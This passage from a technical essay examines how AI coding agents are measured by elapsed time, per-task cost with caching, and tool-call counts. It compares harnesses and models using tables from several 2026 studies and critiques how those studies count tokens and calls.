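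Anthropic's experiment did not vary token speed. The company's researchers have noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because responses slow down when traffic is heavy, but they haven't measured the effect. So there is much better evidence that machine resources change scores than that slow servers do, although the arithmetic above shows how a slow server could.

### What published times can show

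*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports times for seven models in the same harness, OpenCode. Its 109 tasks recreate real coding sessions, with another model playing the user.

| Model | Pass rate | Output tokens per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 74,000 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 29,900 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 42,000 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 41,700 | 24.5 |
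| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 41,600 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 49,800 | 21.0 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 43,400 | 36.2 |

GPT-5.5 took about half as long as the next fastest model, partly because it wrote the fewest tokens. But token counts don't explain all the differences in time. GLM-5.1 took 14 minutes longer than the other GLM model despite writing almost the same number of tokens, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 76% more than Opus 4.6 in nearly the same time. Wu and colleagues warn that server location or other infrastructure may have affected the times. The table is a fair record of how long these services took, but we can't tell from it how much of GLM-5.1's delay comes from the model.

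Keeping the model and changing the harness avoids part of this problem. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) did this on investment-banking tasks, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. With GPT-5.2, average scores in three harnesses ranged from 54.5 to 56.7 out of 100, but average running time ranged from 977 seconds in OpenCode to 1,771 in OpenHands. With Claude Opus 4.6, the scores were within 0.3 points of each other and the times ranged from 702 to 889 seconds.

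With GPT-5.2, OpenHands was by far the slowest harness, but with Opus it was as fast as OpenCode, so a harness's speed depends on the model it runs. The tasks were in finance, and the size of the differences may not carry over to coding.

*Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research centre imec, tested Claude Code, Codex and Pi on 64 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. imec ran the models itself on rented servers, with Qwen3.8-27B on one Nvidia H200 GPU and GLM-5.3-Flash on four. It kept each harness on its default settings and configured the serving software the same way for all three.

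| Model | Harness | Tasks solved | Output tokens (millions) | Agent time (hours) | Wall-clock time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Codex | 31 | 3.33 | 14.5 | 2.07 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Code | 33 | 3.72 | 16.6 | 2.26 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Pi | 28 | 3.72 | 15.5 | 2.24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Codex | 33 | 2.10 | 6.6 | 1.26 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Code | 32 | 3.97 | 15.25 | 2.48 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Pi | 32 | 3.79 | 15.9 | 2.48 |

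Agent time here is the combined time of all the agents. Several worked at once, so 16.6 hours of work by Claude Code and Qwen took 2.26 hours of elapsed time.

This setup removes differences in hardware, serving software and other customers' traffic, so the remaining differences come from the harness, how well it suits the model, and chance. With GLM, Codex wrote 47% fewer tokens than Claude Code and took 57% less agent time, while solving one more task. With Qwen, it took only 13% less agent time. The numbers of solved tasks deserve more caution than the times, because OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken.

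Faults in a harness can affect timings even when the servers are identical. During the tests, a new version of Claude Code broke caching, and the share of input that the server could reuse fell from 97% to 30%. Responses started later and arrived more slowly. imec used a corrected version for its results. With Pi, one or two agents in a run would get stuck repeating the same text until they reached a four-hour limit. imec left those runs out of Pi's figures because it assumed a fix was coming. Excluding them is reasonable for judging Pi's normal speed, but people who used Pi at the time also had to wait for stuck agents.

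### Should time count at all?

A developer waiting for a fix will care whether it takes one minute or ten, and some work has a deadline, such as repairing a website that is down. Time also limits retries. An hour allows three full attempts at the 978-second run above, or four at the 778-second run. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 87.5% with three attempts and 93.8% with four, although the user still needs a way to tell which one worked. For a team with its own servers, speed also determines how much work gets done. On the same machines, GLM solved 26 tasks an hour in Codex and 12.9 in Claude Code.

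The main objection to wall-clock time is that it measures the provider's servers. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had halved the time to first token and cut the overhead of each exchange with its servers by 80%, by keeping a connection open and rewriting parts of its serving software. These changes make an agent faster without changing anything the model writes. OpenAI also released a small coding model that runs on specialised chips and produces more than 1,000 tokens a second. At 1,000 tokens a second, the invented run would take 602 seconds. Changes like these can make a published time out of date while the pass rate still holds.

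This is a good objection to ranking models by time, but it matters less to someone choosing a product, because the product includes the provider's servers. Time also matters more for some kinds of work than others. The system that tries a small model first makes some tasks slower, so Zhou and colleagues recommend it for work that someone delegates and reviews later, rather than work where the user waits for each response.

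An agent's own behavior can also make it slow. Yuan and colleagues ran Gemma4-31B on data-analysis tasks with its reasoning mode on and off. It averaged 18 turns with reasoning and 109 without. Without reasoning, 95.4% of its edits failed and it kept retrying them. Faster servers would shorten those runs but wouldn't stop the retries.

### Making times comparable

Using fixed hardware is the most direct remedy, but it works only for models whose weights the evaluator can download. The number of agents running at once must also stay fixed. When Yuan and colleagues increased the number of agents from 15 to 25 on the same two GPUs, each response slowed from 30 tokens a second to 10, because the server no longer had enough memory to keep every agent's history ready for reuse. At 10 tokens a second, the invented run would take almost 50 minutes. For models that only their developers can host,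 Anthropic suggests running the benchmark at several times of day and on several days to average out some of the noise.

An evaluator can also recalculate every run at a standard token speed. At 80 tokens a second, both versions of the invented run take 878 seconds, as they should, because the agent behaved the same way in both. The calculation requires a trajectory with token counts and the duration of each tool call. This method works well for comparing harnesses that use the same model.

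When comparing different models, recalculating times at a standard speed would hide a real advantage of small models, which can be faster because they need less computation for each token. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same speed in tokens doesn't mean the same speed in words. Recalculation can't recover an attempt that a time limit cut short, because nobody knows what the agent would have done next. And if the agent knows its limit, as it has in Terminal-Bench since version 3.0, it may have planned its work around the time available.

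Reporting model time and tool time separately avoids having to choose a standard speed. The invented run would have 460 seconds of model time on one server and 260 on the other, with 518 seconds of tool time on both. But evaluators need to define the boundary between the two. Yuan and colleagues treat everything a subagent does as part of the main agent's tool call, which counts a lot of text generation as tool time. A slow test machine can also distort tool time, just as a slow server distorts model time.

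A few long runs can dominate an average, so reports should also give the median and the 95th percentile. The median describes a typical run, and the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of runs finish, describes a slow one. Even together they can miss the worst cases. If one of the 64 runs with Pi and Qwen had got stuck for four hours, the average would have risen from about 14.5 minutes to 18, but the median would barely have moved. The 95th percentile would not have revealed the problem either, because with 64 runs it doesn't depend on how long the slowest three take. Reports should therefore include the number of attempts that reached the time limit alongside the percentiles.

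An agent that gives up after a minute on every hard task will have a misleadingly low median time. Leaving out failed attempts doesn't fully correct this, because a weaker agent may have solved only the easy, quick tasks. Comparing two agents' times on the tasks both solved is fairer, as long as their pass rates are reported too.

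## Measuring cost

Cost is easier to compare than time because providers charge by the token, so a slow server doesn't make an attempt more expensive. But the bill depends on how much of the input the provider had cached and which price list applied, and a published figure also depends on how the harness counted tokens. Errors in accounting for these factors can be larger than the real difference in cost between two agents.

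### What one attempt costs

Most providers set separate prices for new input, cached input and output. Some also charge for cache writes, which store new input so that later requests can reuse it. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, add up these charges over every request in an attempt:

*Cost = (new input × input price) + (cached input × cached price) + (cache writes × write price) + (output × output price) + charges for paid tools*

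Each input token belongs in only one of the first three terms. If the provider charges for storing a token, it counts as a cache write, not as new input.

Suppose an agent takes 40 turns and each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history. The first request contains 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the last 80,000. Together the requests contain 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 1.64 million input tokens, of which only 80,000 are new. At $3 per million, the input costs $4.92 without caching. If cached tokens cost $0.30 per million, the new tokens cost $0.24 and the other 1.56 million cost $0.47, for a total of about $0.71.

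If an agent resends its full history on every turn and each turn adds *a* tokens, it sends *a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 input tokens over *n* turns, so the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns.

| Turns | Input tokens sent | New tokens | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 420,000 | 40,000 | $1.26 | $0.23 |
| 40 | 1,640,000 | 80,000 | $4.92 | $0.71 |
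| 80 | 6,480,000 | 160,000 | $19.44 | $2.38 |

Caching makes each run much cheaper, but going from 40 turns to 80 still more than triples the bill.

The table leaves out the charge for writing to the cache. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and twice the input price to store it for an hour. At the five-minute rate, the 40-turn run would cost $0.77 instead of $0.71. A test suite that takes longer than five minutes near the end of the run can add to this, because the cache may expire and the provider then has to store almost 80,000 tokens again at $3.75 per million instead of reading them at $0.30.

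Caching also makes output a larger share of the bill. If the model writes 600 tokens per turn and output costs $15 per million tokens, the output comes to $0.36, which is 7% of the total without caching and a third of it with caching.

Real caches are less predictable than this example. In tests by Weinberger and Hozez, caching cut the bill by about 61% for open models and by 69–75% for Claude Sonnet 5. Identical requests sometimes got a full discount, sometimes a partial one and sometimes none. Changing the working directory prevented reuse of the cache, because the harness included the directory's name in its opening instructions. One model received no cached tokens in the Pi harness over three days of testing.

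In Claude Code, about 90% of a new session's opening text was often billed at the cached price because earlier sessions had already stored it. An evaluator who runs hundreds of attempts close together may therefore pay less per attempt than a developer who starts one session in the morning.

The harness's cost report can be wrong too. When Claude Code ran open models under substitute names, it applied its own price table and reported 3.5 times the true cost. The provider's usage records are a safer source.

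### Cost per solved task

Cost per solved task is the money spent on all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of tasks solved. With one attempt per task, it equals the mean cost per attempt divided by the pass rate. Three hypothetical agents, each attempting the same 100 tasks, show how cost per solved task differs from simpler averages.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Cost per successful attempt | Cost per failed attempt | Mean cost per attempt | Cost per solved task |
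|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | $1.00 | $4.00 | $2.20 | $3.67 |
| B | 60 | $1.50 | $0.50 | $1.10 | $1.83 |
| C | 10 | $0.50 | $0.20 | $0.23 | $2.30 |

A costs twice as much as B for the same number of solved tasks, because it keeps spending on tasks it won't solve. It looks cheaper than B only when failed attempts are left out. Users can't know in advance which attempts will fail, so they have to pay for those as well.

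C has by far the lowest mean cost per attempt because it gives up quickly. Cost per solved task corrects for most of this, but C still looks better than A, even though it solves only 10 tasks. Benchmarks should therefore report the pass rate alongside cost per solved task. Cost per solved task also leaves out the time a developer spends discovering that a patch is wrong.

### Is the 40-fold gap real?

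In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev measured tokens per solved task, the same ratio with tokens in place of dollars. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger set of command-line tasks in the style of Terminal-Bench. They chose the tasks at random within eight categories before running any agent. Each of the six combinations of model and harness attempted every task once, with a 15-minute limit and almost the same instructions. Goose and OpenHands-SDK were also limited to 40 turns, but OpenCode was not.

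| Harness | Model | Pass rate | Tokens per solved task | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | Qwen | 48% | 28,142 | 18.0 |
| Goose | MiniMax | 38% | 36,950 | 25.3 |
| OpenHands-SDK | Qwen | 50% | 841,201 | 26.0 |
| OpenHands-SDK | MiniMax | 46% | 843,286 | 24.2 |
| OpenCode | Qwen | 50% | 1,147,740 | 21.7 |
| OpenCode | MiniMax | 46% | 1,546,977 | 27.5 |

With both Qwen and MiniMax, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. The two harnesses' pass rates differed by two percentage points with Qwen and eight with MiniMax (95% interval for the latter: 0 to 18).

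OpenCode took only 9–21% more turns than Goose, so longer runs don't explain the 40-fold gap. Vats and Golev also counted turns in which the agent neither edited a file nor ran a new command. OpenCode averaged about two of these per task, and Goose 0.2 to 0.3. These turns make the user wait, but two out of 22 or 27 can't account for much of the gap.

Goose's token total looks too low. With Qwen, Goose solved 24 of the 50 tasks, so its total was about 675,000 tokens, or 13,500 per attempt, which is only 750 per turn over 18 turns. The same calculation gives about 560 tokens per turn for Goose with MiniMax, and about 26,000 for OpenCode with either model.

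According to Weinberger and Hozez, even Pi, a small harness with four tools, sends at least 1,147 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions before any history builds up. Vats and Golev describe Goose as a heavyweight harness that also inserts a list of the project's files. Goose averaged 750 tokens per turn, so its total probably did not include the whole context each time.

The three totals also came from different kinds of records. Goose gave one number per attempt, while the other two harnesses gave separate figures for input, output and cached tokens, which Vats and Golev added together. Goose's total of 13,500 tokens is a plausible size for the final request of a run, so Goose may have reported only that request. The other two totals may be too high, because some providers already include cached tokens in the input figure, and adding them again would count them twice. Vats and Golev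 argue that the ratio is reliable because it uses totals, but this is true only if the totals count the same things.

OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK are easier to compare because their counts came from the same log format. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands-SDK with Qwen, and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax. The 95% intervals overlap for both models.

Even if the 40-fold gap in tokens were real, the gap in cost would probably be much smaller. In the 40-turn example, 1.64 million input tokens cost $0.71 with caching. A fortieth of those tokens would cost $0.12 if none were read from the cache, so input costs would differ about sixfold.

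The paper's success counts are also slightly inconsistent. The MiniMax pass rates imply 19 solved tasks in Goose and 23 in each of the other harnesses, but the table of failure types lists 17 in Goose, 22 in OpenCode and 21 in OpenHands-SDK. For Goose with Qwen, the pass rate implies 24 solved tasks, but the table lists 23. By the table's counts, the widest gap between harnesses would be 10 points instead of 8. These differences are too small to change the 40-fold ratio much.

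Vats and Golev also cite a 65-fold gap in token use, which they attribute to the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench 2.0. They report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another, using 256.9 million and 3.9 million input tokens "respectively". Taken literally, this means the lower-scoring harness used more tokens. But they also call it "a 65× token difference for a 5.7-point accuracy gain", which suggests that the higher-scoring harness used more.

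The smaller total may be another partial count. Agents on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard attempt 89 tasks five times each, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). If the totals cover a full leaderboard run, 3.9 million tokens works out to fewer than 9,000 per attempt. The number may be this low because it leaves out cached input. The leaderboard doesn't publish enough detail to track the cost of each run. Without the original token records, this second-hand figure is too uncertain to use as evidence about either harness.

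### Cost and accuracy on HAL

A group led by Sayash Kapoor at Princeton University argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that agent evaluations must control for cost. They ran each agent five times on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and plotted accuracy against total cost. *DeltaSelect* (2026) notes that they also showed repeated sampling can distort comparisons between agent designs. An elaborate agent may beat a simple one only because it gets more tries, and the simple agent might do as well on the same budget.

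The group then built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which logs every model call and calculates its cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, science, web browsing and customer service. The attempts cost about $40,000 in total.

HAL shows a Pareto frontier of accuracy and cost for each benchmark. An agent is normally on such a frontier if no other agent is at least as good on both measures and better on one. HAL's version is slightly stricter, because it also excludes an agent if splitting the tasks between two others would give higher accuracy for the same money. On average, fewer than a third of the models tested on a benchmark were on its frontier. The most expensive model tested was on the frontier for only one of nine benchmarks.

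Agents on a frontier can still differ a lot in cost. On USACO, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, Princeton University's *HAL* website lists GPT-5 at 69.1% for $116.63 and o4-mini with low reasoning at 53.1% for $24.60, in the same harness. GPT-5 solved more problems but cost more than three times as much per solved problem as o4-mini.

HAL also shows how the harness affects cost. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 cost $246 in the SeeAct harness and $1,577 in Browser-Use, about six times as much, for a score three points higher. HAL's headline example compares the Browser-Use run with GPT-5 in SeeAct, which cost $171 and scored two points higher, but that comparison changes the model as well as the harness.

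A more expensive harness doesn't necessarily solve more tasks. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project that collects evaluation results in a common format, lists GPT-5.4's results in three harnesses on CocoaBench, another agent benchmark. The model scored 45.1% in both Codex and OpenClaw, at an average cost per task of $0.70 in Codex and $1.00 in OpenClaw. In Cocoa Agent it scored 36.6% at $2.30 per task, so each solved task cost about four times as much as in Codex.

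On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, *Every Eval Ever* lists a cost of $169 for Claude Opus 4.5 in the CORE-Agent harness. Princeton University lists a cost of $87.16 and a much higher score for the same model in Claude Code, so the cost per solved task was about 70% lower with Claude Code.

HAL overstates the cost of SWE-agent runs because Kapoor and colleagues priced all of the input as new, even though SWE-agent uses caching. These figures can't safely be compared with costs from a harness whose cache discounts HAL did count.

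Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed HAL's data in *Just a Wrapper?* (2026) and found that, in the strongest cases, switching from a general-purpose harness to one built for the benchmark gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. In their data, the choice of harness also explained more of the variation in accuracy at a given price than the choice of model did.

The 100-fold figure seems to come from comparing the best results in each harness, which may belong to different models, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the saving from moving one model to another harness. In HAL's own paper, the general-purpose harness was cheaper than the specialised one for all 12 model settings on CORE-Bench Hard. A specialised harness can still save money if it lets a cheaper model reach the same score.

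On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, Princeton University lists two agents that both score 9.2%, though one cost $111.11 and the other $1.74. The expensive agent is o3 in a harness with tools, and the cheaper one is o4-mini in a harness that prompts the model for the answer directly. Because the agents differ in both model and harness, these two results don't show how much of the 64-fold difference in cost is due to the harness.

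Gundlach and colleagues call their work a first pass and say that Claude Opus did the data analysis under their guidance. They studied only a few harnesses, and most of their comparisons used HAL's general-purpose harness as the baseline, so a different baseline would have given different results. The specialised harnesses may also be overfitted to their benchmarks. Most of them appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the harness from the effect of the tasks.

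### Paying for more reasoning

Raising the reasoning effort usually makes an attempt more expensive, but it doesn't always solve more tasks. Kapoor and colleagues compared higher and lower effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and found that accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21. They write in their abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, which is too strong because the 21 include ties.

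In one case, Claude Opus 4.1's score on CORE-Bench Hard fell from 51% to 42% with more reasoning, while the cost rose from $412 to $510. But HAL ran most agents only once, so some of the individual drops in score may be due to chance.

Weinberger and Hozez, of the company PointFive, tested effort more directly by running two Claude models in Claude Code at three effort levels. They chose 25 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each with a human fix that changed at least two files and 40 lines.

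| Model | Effort | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Low | 17 | $0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | High | 18 | $1.89 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Extra high | 16 | $3.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Low | 12 | $1.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | High | 19 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Extra high | 17 | $3.00 |

With high effort, Sonnet solved seven more tasks than with low effort and lost none. Its total bill rose by about $23, or $3.28 for each additional task. For Opus, extra effort mostly added cost, raising the bill by about $21 for a single additional task. Cost per solved task doesn't show this difference directly, because it averages the extra tasks with the ones that low effort already solved.

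These differences are uncertain because there were only 25 tasks. Across the two models, low and extra-high effort gave different results on a task in ten cases. When Weinberger and Hozez reran those cases, both settings solved the task in six. Their main comparison, between low and extra-high effort, was not statistically significant. A secondary comparison found a significant improvement from low to high effort (p = 0.016).

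### Prompts and harnesses in the same study

The effort test was a follow-up to a larger experiment with six open models and Claude Sonnet 5 on 24 small coding tasks. Weinberger and Hozez registered their hypotheses and methods before seeing any results, which made it harder to pick favourable comparisons afterwards. The larger experiment produced 4,644 valid runs in Pi and Claude Code, with 18 versions of the instructions.

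Asking the six open models to develop several approaches before choosing one increased their reasoning tokens by a factor of 2.4 to 7.4 but didn't help them solve more tasks. Their success rate was 95.2% with this instruction and 96.5% with the ordinary one. Repeating the requirements in different words had almost no effect on cost, so the increase came from the extra work the instruction asked for, not its length.

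The harness had a larger effect. On matched runs, Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per solved task as Pi, although both solved nearly every task. Claude Code's opening instructions and tool descriptions were 12 to 15 times as long, and it took two to seven times as many turns. About half of its tool calls ran tests, compared with 22% of Pi's.

This gap would probably be smaller on harder work. Pi usually finished these tasks in five to seven turns, so Claude Code's opening text made up much of the input. In a six-turn run that adds 2,000 tokens per turn, a fixed 16,000-token opening more than triples the input. Over 40 turns, it adds only 39%. When imec ran the two harnesses on larger tasks, they produced similar numbers of output tokens and took similar amounts of time.

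Claude Code also connected to the open models through software that translated between two formats, which could have affected their behavior. But Claude Sonnet 5, which needed no translation, still cost about 15 times as much per success in Claude Code as in Pi before cache discounts.

A later extension showed that the savings from lowering reasoning effort also depend on the harness. Weinberger and Hozez ran Claude Sonnet 5 on five easy tasks in DeepSeek's harness, which by default used heavy reasoning on every request. Adjusting the effort to the task cut the average cost from about $0.28 to $0.07, a 75% saving, and every attempt still succeeded. The same method saved only 19% in Claude Code.

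### Why dollar figures age

Prices can change while the agent stays the same. The price of o3 fell by 80% after its release, so an old cost figure could make it look five times as expensive as it later was. HAL used prices from September 2025, when Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. By August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 cost a third as much. Temporary discounts also cause confusion. When Weinberger and Hozez checked Anthropic's bills, they first found a uniform 33.3% discrepancy, caused by the difference between introductory and standard prices.

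Reporting only token counts would avoid these problems but hide differences in price. The table below applies August 2026 prices from *TraceBench* (2026) to the 40-turn example, with 24,000 output tokens and no write charges.

| Model | New input, per million | Cached input, per million | Output, per million | Run without caching | Run with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 | $8.92 | $1.90 |
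| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 | $8.80 | $1.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $0.20 | $12.00 | $3.57 | $0.76 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | $0.30 | $0.059 | $1.20 | $0.52 | $0.14 |

The token counts are identical in every row, but with caching, GPT-5.5 costs about 13 times as much as MiniMax-M2.7. In practice, the same text would produce different token counts for different models. Pi's opening text, for example, came to 1,147 tokens for one model and 1,642 for another.

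The choice of unit can also change which models look efficient. On HAL, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier of accuracy and token use in three of eight benchmarks, but on the frontier of accuracy and dollar cost in only one.

The most useful record is therefore the number of tokens of each kind, the dollar cost and the date of the price list. Anyone can then recalculate the bill when prices change. The recalculated figure still assumes the same cache hits as the original run, but a different provider or a longer pause between requests could change those.

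## Counting tool calls

Counting tool calls requires no price list and doesn't depend on the speed of a server. But the same piece of work can produce very different counts. Suppose an agent has to read five files:

| How the agent reads them | Main agent's turns | Main agent's calls | Calls including subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Five parallel calls | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| One shell command that prints all five | 1 | 1 | 1 |
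| One call to a subagent, which makes 20 calls of its own | 1 | 1 | 21 |

In the first three rows, the model ends up with the same text. In the last row, it gets only the subagent's report, and the count is 1 or 21 depending on whether the benchmark includes the subagent's calls.

Models differ in how many tool calls they make per turn. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) put six models in the same loop, where they could search a mathematics library or submit code. GPT-5.4 issued three searches at once in 77% of its search turns, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite never made more than one call per turn. Prompts can also set the number of calls per turn, as they did in *W&D* (2026).

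The choice of unit can change which agent looks more efficient. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a desktop with a mouse and keyboard. It counts a click, some typing and a press of Enter as three actions, but as one batch if the agent sends them together. GPT-6 Astra at extra-high reasoning and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low reasoning both scored 91.6%, took 127 seconds per task and made about 20 actions, but Astra sent them in 7 batches and Gemini in 17. In one setup, Kimi K3 sent only 9 batches, but they contained 114 actions.

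### Rules for counting

A benchmark that publishes tool-call counts has to define a call. The simplest definition is one request from the model for one action, however much that action does. Five parallel reads then count as five calls, while a shell command that reads five files counts as one. This means that counts from a command-line harness aren't comparable with counts from a harness with many separate tools. Accepting this limit is better than splitting shell commands into their parts, which quickly becomes arbitrary because one short loop can touch a thousand files.

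When an agent can make tool calls in parallel, a benchmark should report the number of turns as well as the number of calls. In *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026), the reference solutions average 4.92 calls but 3.32 steps, because parallel calls count as one step.

Failed tool calls should count, because the model made them and often needs another turn to recover. But the log should separate calls the harness rejected from commands that ran and crashed. A test run that finds a bug isn't a failed call, even though the command returns an error code.

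The cause of a failed tool call also matters. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) describes a benchmark for coding assistants on which Kimi K2.6 came last. The main problem with its tool calls was malformed arguments, which the researchers traced to OpenRouter, the service through which they reached the model. Counting those calls as the model's errors would blame it for the provider's bug.

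If the model makes another request after receiving an error, that request counts as a new call. Requests that the harness automatically retries after a network failure belong in a separate total, because the model issued only one request. When a run uses subagents, a benchmark should publish one total for the main agent and another for all agents combined. Some logs store a subagent's trajectory separately, so an evaluator who reads only the main file will miss its calls.

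Existing software doesn't always supply an accurate tool-call count. The example in Harbor's documentation has run totals for tokens, cost and steps, but the evaluator has to add up the tool calls from the individual steps. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) warns that a metric in one training library has a name ending in `tool_calls` but records elapsed seconds. The researchers also at first put their own counter in a function that both the agent and the grader used to run tests, so it counted the grader's test runs along with the agent's.

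### The same model in two harnesses

Hu and colleagues counted steps (turns) and tool calls separately when they compared mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Pro. The table shows the averages per task for the Qwen models, from weakest to strongest.

| Model | Steps, mini-SWE-agent | Calls, mini-SWE-agent | Steps, OpenCode | Calls, OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 31 | 30 | 36 | 40 |
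| Qwen3.5-Plus | 90 | 88 | 38 | 57 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 58 | 56 | 38 | 61 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 54 | 52 | 36 | 65 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 44 | 42 | 37 | 72 |

Qwen3.7-Max made 70% more tool calls in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, in slightly fewer steps. If we leave out Qwen3-Max, the order of the other four models by number of calls reverses between the two harnesses. Qwen3.7-Max made the fewest calls of the four in mini-SWE-agent and the most in OpenCode. A leaderboard that rewarded low counts would therefore favour or penalise it depending on the harness.

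Call counts are also a poor guide to token use. Qwen3.7-Max made more calls in OpenCode, and its prompt tokens roughly doubled. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also made more calls there (70 instead of 60), but its prompt tokens fell by 37%. It took about half as many steps, so the harness sent the history fewer times.

On ProgramBench, adding all the parts to mini-SWE-agent raised Qwen3.7-Max's calls by 131%, from 104 to 241 per task. Its steps rose by 28% and its prompt tokens by only 16%, while its score rose by 7.37 points. But more calls don't necessarily produce better programs. With general-purpose subagents, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 332 calls and scored below plain mini-SWE-agent. With the full set of parts, it averaged 334 calls and scored 6.21 points above plain mini-SWE-agent. Since the call counts were almost the same, the difference in score must have come from what the agent used the calls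 for.

### More calls, less money

Podivilov and colleagues publish a sample comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash in the same harness, which is made by the researchers' company, Explyt. With Flash, the number of tool calls is higher, but price and time are lower. The comparison covers 32 sessions, with two simulated users for each of 16 Java tasks.

| Total over 32 sessions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
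|---|---|---|
| Price | $21.20 | $9.13 |
| Time | 18,987 seconds | 10,973 seconds |
| Tool calls | 1,302 | 1,548 |
| Output tokens | 464,235 | 588,772 |
| Output tokens per second | 24 | 54 |
| Sessions that passed the formal checks | 28 | 28 |

An average session cost 66 cents and took about ten minutes with Pro, compared with 29 cents and under six minutes with Flash. Flash cost less even though it wrote more text, probably because its tokens are cheaper. It also produced them more than twice as fast. The differences in price and time are statistically significant, but the 19% rise in calls could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36).

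Some of the extra calls may have been useful. Flash ran 151 shell commands to Pro's 51 and, according to the written reviews, completed builds and tests more often. Pro's count may also be artificially low, because five of its sessions ended in a timeout or an error where Flash finished normally.

Similar scores can also come with very different numbers of tool calls. In *Solve Vision with Code*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 500 visual puzzles. For each one, the agent had to write a program that draws the answer as a video.

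| Agent | Score | Calls per puzzle | Median seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 0.923 | 3.2 | 22 |
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.894 | 9.2 | 105 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.893 | 25.3 | 218 |

Claude Code and Gemini CLI nearly tied, although Gemini CLI made almost three times as many calls. But each row has a different model and a different harness, and the counts come from each harness's own log. Codex's low count could mean that the model needed to explore less or that it did more in each call.

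The relationship between calls and scores also depends on which runs one compares. Among the open-weight models that produced at least one video, those that made more calls tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.88), because the weakest ones often stopped before finishing. Four other open-weight models never called a tool and scored zero. But within Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the quarter of puzzles with the most calls had the lowest scores. Luo and colleagues treat the count as a sign of difficulty, suggesting that agents check and revise more on harder puzzles.

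### Loops, approvals and outside services

An unusually high number of tool calls is a good reason to look for a loop. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a repeated call with the same arguments and the same result. One agent asked three times for an unvisited server without marking it as visited, so it got the same answer each time. Under this definition, running the tests again after an edit isn't a loop if the output changes.

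But if the edit doesn't work, the second test run may give identical output, and *DeLoop*'s definition would count it as a repeat even though the agent has learned that the edit failed. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) handles this case better with a rule for failures, which counts two calls that fail with the same error and no substantive attempt at recovery in between.

Repetition is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a run will fail. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counted a step as repeated only if the agent had already taken the same action in the same state at least twice. Across three sets of tasks, 135 of the 159 runs with such a step failed. Length alone is weaker evidence of failure. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), which looks for defects in how coding agents work, notes that long runs aren't inherently defective, especially when an agent is debugging a whole repository.

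A team could also use counts to estimate how often an agent will interrupt someone for approval, but it would need to count calls by type rather than use the total. Suppose a harness requires approval for edits and commands but not for reads. The run on the Django bug, with two reads, two edits and one test run, would need three approvals. The command-line version makes four calls and could need approval for all of them, because even reading a file is a command. The command that contains both edits would also be harder to review.

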